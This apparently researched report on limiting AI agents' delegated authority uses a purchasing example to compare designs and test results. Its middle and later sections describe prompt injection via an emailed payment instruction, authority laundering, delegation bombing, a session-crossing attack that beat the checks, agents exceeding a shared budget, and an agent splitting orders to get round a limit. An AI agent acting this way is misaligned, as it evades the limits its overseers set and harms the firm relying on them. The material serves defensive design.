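These conditions come from several proposals. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents can do with delegated access, includes the conditions on operations and depth. It also compares the two grants' purposes, their data labels and where they let the agent send data. It refuses any grant from a parent whose own grant is inactive or has a depth of zero. The budget condition comes from *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, which reserves the child's limits from what the parent has left. The expiry condition comes from AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), a draft specification for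 managing AI agents' identity and access.

All six relations are transitive, so a system can check a chain of any length one link at a time. If the packaging sub-agent's grant fits within the purchasing agent's, and the purchasing agent's fits within the manager's, then the sub-agent's also fits within the manager's. But each check compares only two grants. Two sub-agents could each receive $15,000, which is within the purchasing agent's $20,000 limit, and together exceed that limit unless the system sets money aside for each grant.

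The parent's authority may also have changed since it received its grant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore says agents may delegate only within their current authority, and recommends rechecking authority at every privileged action, especially after a hand-over, delay or retry.

Attenuation alone allows generous grants. A child with the same suppliers, amounts and expiry date as its parent would pass every test as long as its depth was lower. Tomašev and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* both call for a stricter rule, under which the child receives only what its part of the task requires. This is safer but harder to automate. A program can tell whether one grant fits within another by comparing them, but it would have to understand the task to tell whether a grant is necessary.

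### A grant from the purchasing agent

Suppose that on Monday, December 7, the manager asks for 2,000 cartons by Friday. The four sub-agents have already spent $6,500 this month, which leaves $13,500. The purchasing agent proposes this grant to the packaging sub-agent:

| Field | Purchasing agent's authority | Proposed grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Create purchase orders | Create purchase orders | Passes: same operation |
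| Resources | Approved suppliers in four categories | Approved packaging suppliers | Passes: part of the parent's list |
| Amount per purchase | $5,000 | $4,000 | Passes: lower |
| Budget | $13,500 remaining | $6,000 | Passes: lower |
| Expiry | December 31 | December 11 | Passes: earlier |
| Further hand-overs | 1 | 0 | Passes: lower |

The sub-agent can now place the $3,800 carton order. It can't place an order for $4,300, although the purchasing agent could. If the purchasing agent had proposed a budget of $15,000, the system would have refused the grant, because only $13,500 remained. It would also have refused a grant that included a supplier not on the approved list.

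If an agent tries to grant permissions it doesn't have, the system in *DelegateGuard* rejects the grant before the sub-agent can do any work. In one example, an orchestrator may read and transform confidential contract data and send it to the user or to internal destinations. It can let a formatting agent transform the data and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant.

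*Bounded Agents* handles an oversized grant by cutting it down. The surrounding infrastructure calculates the child's scope as the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope of the child's role:

S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S_role(child)

If the role of packaging buyer covered six suppliers and the purchasing agent had approval for only four, the sub-agent would get those four. This can keep a task moving, but the sub-agent might discover halfway through that it lacks a permission it needs. Refusing the delegation reveals the problem earlier. Either way, a system outside the agents has to calculate the permissions, because an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise set its own limits.

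*Bounded Agents* also gives each session a budget with six ceilings. They cover delegation depth, the cumulative damage actions could do, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combination of domains, and the cost of computing. These ceilings can only fall as authority moves down the chain.

*AESP* adds a human decision, because a sub-agent comes into existence only when the person at the top of the chain signs its certificate and policy. The purchasing agent could divide the work, but the manager would decide which agents could receive it. As with Fairleigh Dickinson's letters, every new delegate needs a signature from a person with the right to appoint one. This requirement suits a firm with four permanent purchasing sub-agents better than a system that creates dozens of temporary ones for each task.

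### Depth limits

*Overlaying Governance*, a framework by two Huawei researchers, uses *K* for how many further hand-overs a grant allows. Under the universities' rules, a Fairleigh Dickinson letter has *K* = 0, and an Adelaide delegation has *K* = 1 if the council allows sub-delegation. Saskatchewan's rule gives *K* = 1 in general and *K* = 2 for the approved contracts.

UNOPS sets no maximum number of levels, but each step goes to a direct report, so a chain ends at the bottom of the organisation chart. AI agents have no such chart, and each agent could start another indefinitely. Designers therefore have to choose a maximum, which is five levels in *AESP*. AEGIS requires every implementation to publish its own maximum. An agent at the maximum depth may act but may not delegate.

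A depth limit does little to restrict the total number of agents. If each agent could start four others, the fifth level alone would have 1,024. The AEGIS draft calls it "delegation bombing" when an agent starts sub-agents so quickly that it overwhelms the system evaluating them. The draft treats creating a sub-agent as an action that needs authorization, so a firm can also limit how often agents do this.

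### The types of delegation in *Overlaying Governance*

*Overlaying Governance* distinguishes six types of delegation. The examples here apply them to the manufacturer:

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The recipient acts for the delegator without constraints | A replacement takes over everything the purchasing agent may do |
| Scoped | The recipient gets only some of the delegator's actions or resources | Orders from packaging suppliers only |
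| Conditional | The authority applies only while a condition holds | Orders only while fewer than 500 cartons are in stock |
| Depth-bounded | At most *K* further hand-overs | The packaging sub-agent may not delegate |
| Temporal | The condition is a time or date | Orders until Friday |
| Group | Several principals must authorise the delegation | The manager and the head of finance both agree |

One grant can combine several types. The packaging sub-agent's grant is scoped, depth-bounded and temporal, and the firm could add the condition about stock.

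Full delegation resembles the temporary transfer at Toronto Metropolitan. The university still requires people to keep their own user names and passwords, so its records can distinguish the stand-in from the absent employee. *Overlaying Governance* likewise requires each agent to have its own identity. A purchasing agent that gave its own credential to a replacement would in effect be sharing a password, and the ordering system couldn't show which of the two had placed an order.

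The framework stores delegations as links in a graph and checks the graph whenever an agent requests access. An agent can open a document only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open it. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs. The paper proves that, under its stated assumptions, the system never authorises an agent unless the chain starts with a person who has the requested access.

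The added checks were fast enough for practical use in the paper's tests. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agents and their delegations. The mean more than doubled because some checks took much longer. The tests used artificial data and extended each chain by at most two links beyond the first agent, so longer chains in real firms might be slower.

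### Deciding whether one scope is narrower

A program can easily check that $4,000 is less than $5,000 and that December 11 comes before December 31, and it can compare two lists of suppliers. But many scopes are descriptions, such as "packaging materials" or "routine maintenance", which a program can't compare without further information. *Overlaying Governance* explains that attenuation needs a "semantic ordering" of scopes, which defines which scopes fall within which others. The right ordering depends on the field, and the paper leaves it to whoever designs the policy.

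The framework can rely on existing structure for some of this. A document belongs to a folder, which belongs to a workspace, which belongs to an organisation, and a program can follow these links. The manufacturer could arrange its catalogue in the same way, with cartons under packaging and packaging under supplies. But shipping labels could go under either packaging or office supplies, so whoever arranges the catalogue also decides which sub-agent may buy them.

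Actions are harder than resources to rank from narrow to broad. Changing an order's quantity from 100 to 10,000 could commit the firm to far more money, even though permission to change an order sounds narrower than permission to create one. *Overlaying Governance* therefore describes restricting the resources an agent can reach as more practical than restricting every action it might take.

Two scopes can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, one might allow "orders up to $4,000 from any approved supplier" and another "orders up to $5,000 from packaging suppliers". The first has a lower limit but more suppliers. A parent with either scope couldn't grant the other, although it could grant their overlap, which is orders up to $4,000 from packaging suppliers.

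*DelegateGuard* compares purposes by name. "Contract.summarize/format" counts as narrower than "contract.summarize", so the formatting agent's purpose passes the check. The comparison is simple, but it works only if whoever chose the names was right that formatting is part of summarising. The check also can't establish that an action serves its stated purpose. The system should refuse a grant whose scope it can't compare, as with a gap in an authority matrix.

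### What sub-agents inherit in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex are AI agents for programming, made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task, and a sub-agent inherits most of its permissions unless the user narrows them.

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (2026), a sub-agent in Claude Code inherits every tool available to sub-agents unless the user lists the tools it may or may not have. Anthropic's reference for developers who build their own agents gives the same default. In Claude Code, the available tools are the main conversation's built-in and connected external tools, except for a short list that the product withholds from sub-agents. Sub-agents normally run in the background, where they also lose some of the other built-in tools.

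A sub-agent in Claude Code inherits the main conversation's permission mode, which determines when the agent must ask the user before acting. If the main conversation skips permission requests, so does the sub-agent, even if its own definition specifies a stricter mode.

A sub-agent's permissions can sometimes be wider than its parent's. When the main conversation uses the standard manual mode, a sub-agent's definition can specify a mode that accepts file edits automatically. The definition can also connect the sub-agent to external tools that the main conversation lacks. Strict attenuation would forbid both. One defence is that the extra authority comes from the user who sets up the definition, so the main agent isn't granting authority it doesn't have. This defence is weaker if the user asks Claude to write the definition, as the documentation suggests, and doesn't read the result.

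Codex has similar defaults. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as it stood in June 2026, a sub-agent inherits the user's current sandbox policy, which restricts what its commands can reach. Codex also applies any sandbox or approval choices the user has made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file has different defaults. The user can make an individual sub-agent read-only.

In June, Codex sub-agents couldn't start further sub-agents by default. OpenAI advised users to keep this limit unless they needed deeper delegation, because a broad instruction could otherwise set off repeated rounds of new agents and increase cost and delay. OpenAI's September 2026 documentation no longer lists the setting for this limit, but sub-agents still inherit the sandbox policy. Sub-agents in ChatGPT Work, which run on OpenAI's systems, use the tools available to the parent chat.

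The products also differ in when an agent may delegate. In June, Codex started sub-agents only if the user explicitly asked, which resembles Adelaide's default. By September, it could also start them when a project's standing instructions called for it. ChatGPT can delegate on its own initiative at its highest setting, Ultra. Claude Code delegates whenever a task fits a sub-agent's description, unless the user has blocked this, so its default is closer to UNOPS's.

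Claude Code chooses a sub-agent by its written description, such as "expert code reviewer", without checking that the sub-agent is good at reviewing code. A UNOPS employee, by contrast, has to complete training before a delegation takes effect. A user can list the types of sub-agent that an agent is allowed to start, a restriction much like the meta-permissions that Tomašev and colleagues propose. But the list works only for an agent that runs the main conversation, and Claude Code ignores it in a sub-agent's definition.

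Broad inheritance is convenient for programming, since a sub-agent without the right tools would often fail, but it would be a poor default for the manufacturer. The sub-agent for office supplies would start with access to every spare-parts supplier and keep it until someone thought to remove it.

### When a specialist needs more authority than its delegator

People in a firm often ask for help from colleagues who have powers they lack. For example, a department head who wants a contract checked goes to the legal department, whose authority to approve legal terms comes from its own place in the firm. The department head is requesting help, not granting authority, so the rule against granting more authority than one has doesn't apply.

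AEGIS allows the same arrangement among AI agents. In one example, a coordinating agent asks a forensic agent to investigate a computer. The coordinator can search network records, and it passes on this permission for that computer only. The forensic agent can also run a deep scan, which the coordinator can't, because the system grants the forensic agent that permission directly. Attenuation applies only to the authority that came from the coordinator, but the record of any scan must show the whole chain.

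An agent can combine independent permissions of this kind with delegated ones to do something nobody authorised. The AEGIS draft describes this as the most important way for delegation to fail. Suppose the forensic agent also has its own permission to send data to internal services. It could search the records under the coordinator's grant and then send the results to a service that forwards them outside the firm, and each step would be within a valid grant.

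An agent might even exploit this by asking a more powerful agent to do something the first agent isn't permitted to do, which AEGIS calls authority laundering. A lawyer or an accountant might ask who wants the work and why, but a specialist AI agent might not.

One of the draft's suggested defences is to refuse an action if the request traces back to an agent that lacks the authority for it. Applying this rule to every case would also stop the legitimate deep scan, since the coordinator has no authority to run one. The firm would need a list of the specialist services each agent may request, separate from the list of the agent's own powers. AEGIS also requires the system to evaluate combinations of delegated and independent authority as a single action. This addresses the leak more directly, but someone still has to work out which combinations are dangerous.

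### When the purpose of a grant is lost

An agent that delegates a task can pass on the limits of a grant but leave out the reason for the grant. Suppose the manager asks for 2,000 food-safe cartons for an export customer. The purchasing agent shortens this to "buy 2,000 cartons by Friday at the best price". The packaging sub-agent finds ordinary cartons for $3,800 from an approved supplier. The order meets every condition in the sub-agent's grant, but the firm can't use the cartons because they aren't food-safe.

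Surapani and colleagues describe a common weakness of longer chains. An orchestrator summarises the task and gives a sub-agent only part of the description. The usual digital permissions, such as "read files", don't supply the missing details because they don't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive the results or when the task is finished.

The loss can also help an attacker. In an example from the same review, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the sub-agent pays. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the instruction came from an email.

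Attenuation would prevent this payment if the finance sub-agent's only authority came from the user's request, because permission to read can't be passed on as permission to pay. Attenuation wouldn't prevent it if the sub-agent had its own payment permission, as specialists often do. The system would then need to check the payment against the purpose of the task as well as the sub-agent's permissions.

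Context can easily be lost when Claude Code delegates a task. A custom sub-agent normally starts without the conversation's history and works from a task description that the main agent writes. Two of the built-in sub-agents, one for exploring code and one for doing research for plans, also start without the user's file of standing instructions, to save time and money. They could miss a warning in that file that a folder is out of date. Sub-agents also lack the main agent's tool for asking the user questions. At UNOPS, by contrast, staff are supposed to consult the person who delegated to them when they are uncertain.

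One remedy is to send the original request along with each hand-over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes passing the original intent and any policy obligations down the chain with the task. The packaging sub-agent could then see that the cartons had to be food-safe, but it would also see the rest of the manager's message, perhaps including the customer's name and the price of the export deal, which it doesn't need. It would be safer to write the important requirements into the grant as limits where possible. If the grant covered only suppliers of food-safe cartons, a careless summary couldn't remove that requirement.

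## How authority adds up across a chain

Even if every grant in a delegation chain is narrower than the one before it, the agents at the end may together be able to do more than the person at the top intended. The excess appears only when someone adds up several grants, orders or permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of groups of agents that acquire abilities no single agent has and no principal approved. The purchasing agent's chain could exceed its authority in much simpler ways, such as by overspending the monthly budget.

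### One budget for four sub-agents

Suppose the purchasing agent gives each of its four sub-agents a budget of $20,000 a month, the same as its own. No single grant exceeds the agent's own budget, but together the sub-agents can spend $80,000 a month.

A firm with four human buyers avoids this by giving their department one budget and charging every order to it. The finance system adds up the orders, so no buyer needs to know what the others have bought.

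AI agents may overspend a shared budget even when they can see the total. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. One agent planned the work, one ran the commands and one checked the results. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and still did so in four out of five when the agents could see the running count. When the surrounding software kept the count and blocked the 21st command, every run stopped at 20, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Five runs of one task is a small test, but the result fits a more general argument. Heng shows that agents that check only their own spending can't protect a shared total, because several valid purchases can together exceed it. The firm needs either a ledger that approves each purchase or a quota for each agent.

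Quotas are simpler because sub-agents that each get $5,000 a month don't have to coordinate. But the packaging sub-agent might need $7,000 in December while the cleaning sub-agent needs only $1,000, and the quotas would then block a purchase the firm could afford. A shared ledger avoids this, although one sub-agent could use up the budget before another needs an urgent spare part. The firm could also combine the two, reserving $3,000 for each sub-agent and keeping $8,000 in a common pool.

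A system that uses quotas has to subtract each one from the parent's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring the work of AI agents, does this whenever one agent hands work to another. After the $6,000 grant to the packaging sub-agent on December 7, the purchasing agent would have $7,500 left for itself and the other three sub-agents. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a parent that handed over minus $1,000 would have increased its own budget by $1,000. The next version fixed the error.

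*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) extends the rule to a whole tree of agents. For every agent A, it requires that:

own spending(A) + sum of budgets(children of A) ≤ budget(A)

An agent without children can spend no more than its own budget. If all of a parent's children stay within their budgets, including whatever they pass on, the parent's branch stays within its budget too. Applying the same reasoning at each level shows that the whole tree can't spend more than the first agent received. A program can check a planned division of the budget before any agent starts work.

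A shared ledger must also handle simultaneous orders. Suppose the month's total is $17,000 when two sub-agents check it at the same moment, one to spend $2,500 and the other $2,000. Each order alone fits under the $20,000 limit, so both go ahead and the total reaches $21,500. To prevent this, the ledger must lock the total while it checks and records each order. If the $2,500 order goes first, the second check starts from $19,500 and the ledger rejects the $2,000 order.

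*Token Budgets* found this race between parallel sub-agents in 11 of the incidents it catalogues. In its tests, a counter without a lock overshot the budget in all 30 runs, and a correctly locked counter never did. The budgets covered charges for running AI models, but a purchasing budget has the same problem. The paper also describes a version in the programming language Rust, in which code that tries to spend the same allowance twice won't compile. This version performs no better than a correct lock, but it protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

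If the connection fails just after the packaging sub-agent submits its $3,800 order, the firm may not know whether the supplier received it. If the ledger then releases the money, another sub-agent could spend it, and the firm might owe both amounts. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the amount reserved until the outcome is clear. The ledger also has to recognise a sub-agent that crashes and restarts under a new identity, so that it doesn't get a new budget.

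### Splitting a large order

Even a perfect monthly ledger doesn't stop the purchasing agent from getting around its limit per purchase by splitting an order. Suppose the factory needs $12,000 of spare parts. Under ACC's sample matrix, that order needs approval from the subsidiary's chief executive. But the purchasing agent could place three orders of $4,000 without that approval, because each is within its $5,000 limit per purchase and together they are within its $20,000 limit for the month.

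US government employees make many small purchases with payment cards, and federal rules forbid them to split a purchase to avoid the requirements for larger ones. Auditors have found many apparent violations. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing* covers a group of New Jersey hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The department's inspector general had already investigated card abuse by the hospitals' engineering staff and wanted to know whether other staff were splitting purchases too. The auditors reviewed 76 card transactions and found inappropriate splitting in 64 (84%), involving 19 cardholders in six services. From this sample, they estimated that staff made about 4,750 split purchases, worth $8.9 million, between December 2012 and May 2014. They blamed disregard for the rules and managers who didn't hold anyone accountable.

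The problem looks smaller across the whole department. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) searched a year of card data for purchases with the same date, cardholder and card number that together exceeded the $10,000 threshold. It found 12,144 potential split purchases, made up of more than 47,000 transactions and worth over $188 million, or 3.43% of spending on the cards. The assessment didn't examine the individual transactions, so some of these groups may have been legitimate separate purchases.

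NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), which covers the US National Archives, describes a cardholder with a $5,000 limit who paid the same company $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart. The payments, which totalled $5,794.71, were on the same purchase request and covered a single truck shipment from two places in Los Angeles to a presidential library.

A firm can run a similar search before placing an order, when it can still prevent the split. But VA's criteria would work poorly for AI agents, because three sub-agents could each place one of the $4,000 orders, or one sub-agent could place them on three consecutive days. The National Archives case suggests that the original request is a better criterion. If every order carried the number of the manager's request, the ordering system could add up all orders for that request, whichever agent placed them.

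Some purchases would be split into orders that don't share a common request, so the system could also add up orders for similar goods from the same supplier over a week. This would flag some ordinary repeat orders, so it would be better to hold flagged orders for a person to review than to refuse them.

VA's definition of a split purchase requires intent, which an auditor can investigate by questioning the buyer and reading emails. An AI agent might divide an order after a refusal because smaller orders complete the task. The firm can apply the $5,000 limit to the combined amount in every case, without determining whether the agent was trying to evade it.

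### A limit on the wrong quantity

A limit can also fail because it applies to the wrong quantity. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, even though his trading desk had a risk limit of €125 million. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains why the limit didn't stop him.

The limit applied to the desk's net position, which is roughly what it had bought minus what it had sold. This was reasonable because, as Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) explains, this kind of trading involves buying one portfolio and selling a very similar one at a slightly different price. As long as both sides are real, they largely offset each other, so the risk is low even if the total amounts are high.

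Kerviel made real bets on the direction of the market and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction. His manager checked the net position as required, but the fictitious trades made it look small. Kerviel cancelled them before anyone had to confirm or settle them, then entered new ones. In October 2007, the bank's risk department noticed that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of holdings in three companies. A week later, Kerviel's concealed position reached €30 billion.

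By January 18, 2008, he had built a new position of €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had made and hidden in 2007. According to the inspectors, the bank had no controls on cancelled trades or on positions with a high nominal value (their full size before offsetting). They thought such controls would probably have revealed the fraud. The controls might still not have been enough, because staff also failed to follow up warnings. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, reports that his trades triggered 93 alerts and that staff accepted his explanations too readily.

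The purchasing agent's monthly limit could have the same flaw if the ledger subtracts refunds. Suppose the agent orders $15,000 of goods and records a $12,000 return that never happens. The ledger shows net spending of $3,000, so the agent can still spend $17,000 that month. The ledger should count every order in full and subtract a refund only when the supplier's money arrives. The firm could also cap total orders before refunds, much as the bank could have monitored nominal positions.

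### Incompatible powers in one hand

Kerviel also hid profits with accounting entries that the bank normally left to trading assistants, who belonged to a separate operations division and were supposed to provide a first check on the traders. But the computer system let traders make the entries too, so in the terms used for AI agents, Kerviel had permission to make them but not the authority.

The bank's division of work was an example of segregation of duties, the rule that no single person controls several critical steps of one transaction. In purchasing, these steps might be adding a supplier, placing an order, confirming delivery and approving payment. Someone who controlled all four could invent a supplier, order goods from it, confirm a delivery that never happened and approve the payment. If different people controlled each step, the fraud would need several people to cooperate or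 one to be careless.

Firms and public bodies often fall short of this rule. GAO's *VHA Purchase Cards* (2004), an audit of veterans' hospitals by the US Congress's audit office, found inadequate segregation of duties and split purchases. The National Archives' inspector general reported 11 card purchases without enough proof that the agency had received and accepted the goods. Federal guidance calls for independent confirmation of receipt, where appropriate, so that the cardholder's word isn't the only evidence.

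Attenuation doesn't separate these duties, because an agent can combine valid grants from different sources. The purchasing agent might give the packaging sub-agent authority to place orders, and the agent that maintains the catalogue might give it permission to add suppliers. The sub-agent could then buy from a supplier it had added itself.

The simplest remedy is to never give the same agent both permissions. A more flexible rule lets an agent perform either step, but not both for the same transaction. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which studies how authority is distributed in AI agent systems, traces the rule in computer security to Clark and Wilson's 1987 work. Later researchers showed that effective separation may depend on a person's past actions as well as their fixed permissions. For example, two buyers could each confirm delivery of the other's orders but not their own.

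*L3M* (2026), software for running AI agents, builds in some separation. An agent can grant permissions to its children but never to itself, and an agent that prepares an outgoing letter can't deliver it. The same approach can separate an agent that builds a program from one that runs it, with the second agent receiving the program with a digital fingerprint and unable to change it. The manufacturer could have one sub-agent prepare an order and another submit it, with a fingerprint to show that the supplier, price and delivery address hadn't changed in between.

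But agents with separate names may still be under the same control. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), when agents can approve one another's requests, their formal separation amounts to self-approval. A purchasing agent could create a sub-agent and instruct it to confirm a delivery. The firm's records would show two agents, although the first had directed both the purchase and the confirmation.

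A ban on combinations of actions avoids this problem because it applies no matter which agent takes each step. The system keeps a list of action types that must not occur together in one session, such as "add supplier" and "create order". Once any agent in the session has done one, the system blocks the other. This is stricter than segregation of duties, which would let two people split the steps. The manufacturer would have to add new suppliers in a separate session, preferably under someone else's control.

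### Permissions left over from earlier work

Incompatible powers can also accumulate over time. When a buyer moves to another department, the old signing limit ends, but the buyer may keep access to the old department's systems. Those systems may attach permissions to the person's account, where they remain until someone removes them.

The National Archives had a version of this problem with its payment cards. Each card worked only with standard types of merchant, and cardholders had to request any others. Once the agency added a type, the cardholder could use it until the agency removed it, but the agency's Office of Inspector General (NARA OIG) found no process for removing types. In 19 of the 24 non-standard purchases it sampled, the agency hadn't collected enough information to justify adding the merchant type.

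AI agents can keep permissions in the same way. Subbarayalu, in *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, gives the example of a marketing agent that still has access to live customer data three months after its campaign ended, because nobody shut it down. An agent can also gain abilities without a new grant. In another of Subbarayalu's examples, an agent that was only supposed to read and summarise can send notifications to outside partners after someone connects it to a new service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that even within a single task, a sub-agent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and stored data may remain available after the agent loses access to the source.

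Suppose the office-supplies sub-agent helps tidy the supplier catalogue in November and gets permission to add suppliers, with no expiry date. In December, it gets authority to order up to $4,000 of goods. The sub-agent can now add a supplier and buy from it, because its powers are the sum of all its current grants. A check that compares only the December grant with the purchasing agent's authority would miss this.

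The firm should therefore compare each new grant with everything the recipient already holds, as a manager should when an employee changes roles. It could instead create a new sub-agent for each task, with its own identity and only that task's permissions, which is much easier with software than with people. The firm would still have to remove the old sub-agent's permissions, or at least set them to expire.

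### Limits on a whole session

*Bounded Agents* combines several of these remedies in one design. It represents an agent's scope as four lists:

- R, the resources the agent may use
- A, the types of action it may take
- D, the classes of data it may handle
- X, the combinations of actions it may not take in one session

A child receives the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role, which the system calculates list by list:

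S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means keeping only the items on both lists, and ∪ means keeping every item on either list. Each delegation down the chain can therefore shorten the lists of permitted things and lengthen the list of forbidden combinations, but not the reverse.

The design also limits damage with a running budget. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for its "blast radius", based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard an action is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. Each agent has a ceiling on cumulative damage, and a child inherits whatever its parent has already used. The agent can reach a resource only if:

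- the resource is in the agent's scope, and
- its score ≤ the agent's ceiling − the amount already used

The paper proves that the set of reachable resources can't grow from one link to the next. The child's list contains only resources on its parent's list. The child's budget ceiling is no higher than the parent's and the amount already used is no lower, so the child has no more budget left than the parent. Any resource that passes both the list and budget tests for the child therefore passes them for the parent, and the same reasoning applies at every further link.

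Suppose the manager has a ceiling of 1.00 and the session has already used 0.10. The paper's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover. The purchasing agent then has a ceiling of 0.70, with 0.60 left, so it could reach the team document but not the customer record. The packaging sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.49, with 0.39 left, so it could reach the calendar entry but not the team document, even if both were in its scope.

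The proof covers a single line from manager to sub-agent, so it doesn't limit what several sub-agents can do together. If the four sub-agents each start with 0.39 and the system counts their use separately, together they could use 1.56, which is more than the manager's ceiling. The firm would still need one shared ledger for all four, as it does for money.

A second proof covers forbidden combinations. Suppose every outcome the firm wants to prevent requires at least two types of action, and the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one required pair for each outcome. The system records each type of action taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. No series of permitted actions can then produce an outcome the firm wants to prevent.

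For example, the list might forbid reading a confidential document and sending an external message in the same session. An attacker could try to get around this by having the agent read the document, write its contents to a file and send the file internally. The implementation therefore also accepts ordered sequences of three or more actions. The firm can exempt a pair that a particular task needs, but only before the session starts, and agents can't add exemptions.

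### Tests of the session limits

The paper evaluated the design on 3,154 instances, most of them from InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo, three public collections of tests for AI agents. Before each action, the system checked the agent's identity, its scope and budgets, the link to the current task, any required approval, the availability of the audit record and the stated purpose of the session. If any check failed, the system blocked the action.

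| Test | Instances | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains | 99 | Chains of two to eight links, with both valid and invalid actions | All 99 gave the expected result |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Check whether the system blocks an attacker's tool call | Successful data theft fell from 100% to 0%; direct harm fell from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Attack tools in ten scenarios | No disruptive attacks succeeded; 30% of stealthy ones did |
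| AgentDojo, compromised model | 609 | Insert an attack after the agent's first legitimate tool call | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%; destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%; manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | Measure how often a live model completes the user's task | Completion fell by 13.9 or 8.6 percentage points, depending on approval |
| Adaptive attacks | 43 | Variants of 23 scenarios designed with full knowledge of the system | The system blocked 23 of 24 prohibited variants |

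The compromised-model test inserts the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This is useful because the result depends only on what the outside checks can stop, not on whether a particular model falls for a trick. The test isn't a worst case, since a real attacker might spread harmful actions over many steps or adapt after each refusal.

The system does well against data theft because it bans combinations of actions, and stealing data usually requires both reading it and sending it somewhere. It does less well against direct harm in InjecAgent, where the harmful actions were single ones within the agent's scope, which a ban on combinations can't catch. The system also doesn't check the details of each action. If the packaging sub-agent may create orders, the system treats an order for 200,000 cartons the same as one for 2,000, so the purchasing agent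 would still need its dollar limits and its list of approved suppliers.

One of the six ceilings limits irreversible effects, and it might incidentally stop a split order. In one adaptive attack, the agent attempted three transfers with a ceiling of two, and the system blocked the third. A ceiling of two orders would stop the last of the three $4,000 purchases, but it would also stop a legitimate third order.

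The protection made the agents less useful. In the paper's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over three runs, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated approval. In the banking tests, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approval and to 58.8% with it. In the travel tests, simulated approval removed the loss. A firm would also have to count the time that real people spend on approvals.

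A ban on combinations may not be the only way to get this level of protection. The paper also tested Progent, another system that checks tool calls outside the model, using handwritten policies. Both systems reduced measured attack success to zero in the available tests and were similarly useful, though Progent completed slightly more tasks in banking and office work.

### The list of forbidden combinations

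The second proof in *Bounded Agents* depends above all on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In the paper's tests, removing one pair from the InjecAgent list raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%, and an incomplete list in Agent Security Bench let every disruptive attack through. Even in the main compromised-model test, four of the 18 successful attacks deleted files because the list didn't forbid reading and deleting in the same session. The other 14 looked like part of the user's task because the system compared only general types of action.

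The paper proposes a four-step method for writing the list. The firm sorts its tools into types of action, lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, works out which actions each outcome requires, and calculates the share of outcomes that the list covers. The list can be fairly short, and the paper used seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences for 32 office tools. But a score of 100% means only that the list covers every outcome someone thought to include. The manufacturer would have to anticipate attackers' goals, which someone writing a list for a public set of tests can look up.

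Actions also have to be classified correctly. In Agent Security Bench, the remaining successful attacks used two data-export tools that the test setup had classified as ordinary writing. With the correct label, the existing ban on reading and sending externally would have blocked the attacks. Labels that are too broad can also block harmless work.

The proof also assumes that the system decides on one action at a time. If two sub-agents proposed the two halves of a forbidden pair at the same moment, separate checks could approve both, as with the two orders that exceeded the monthly budget. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* singles out this assumption and the assumption that the restrictions are adequate. The infrastructure that keeps the record and enforces the rules must also be secure.

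The evidence comes from synthetic tests, not a working business, and the paper's author designed the adaptive attacks. In the one prohibited variant that got through, the agent read the data in one session and sent it in the next. The system allowed this because each session starts with an empty record. The office-supplies sub-agent could do much the same by adding a supplier in November and ordering from it in December. To catch this, the firm would need a record that lasts across sessions, which it already needs to enforce the $20,000 monthly limit.

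## Approval above the limit

Suppose the spare-parts sub-agent finds a replacement gearbox for $7,200. The purchasing agent's limit is $5,000, so the ordering system holds the order until someone with more authority decides. Passing a decision up this way is called escalation. It protects the firm only if the approver has the time and information to refuse, and data from 2026 suggest that people who approve AI agents' requests often have neither.

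### The path of a request

A firm must decide in advance who receives a request, how that person proves their identity, and what happens if nobody answers. Rijo calls these arrangements the escalation path.

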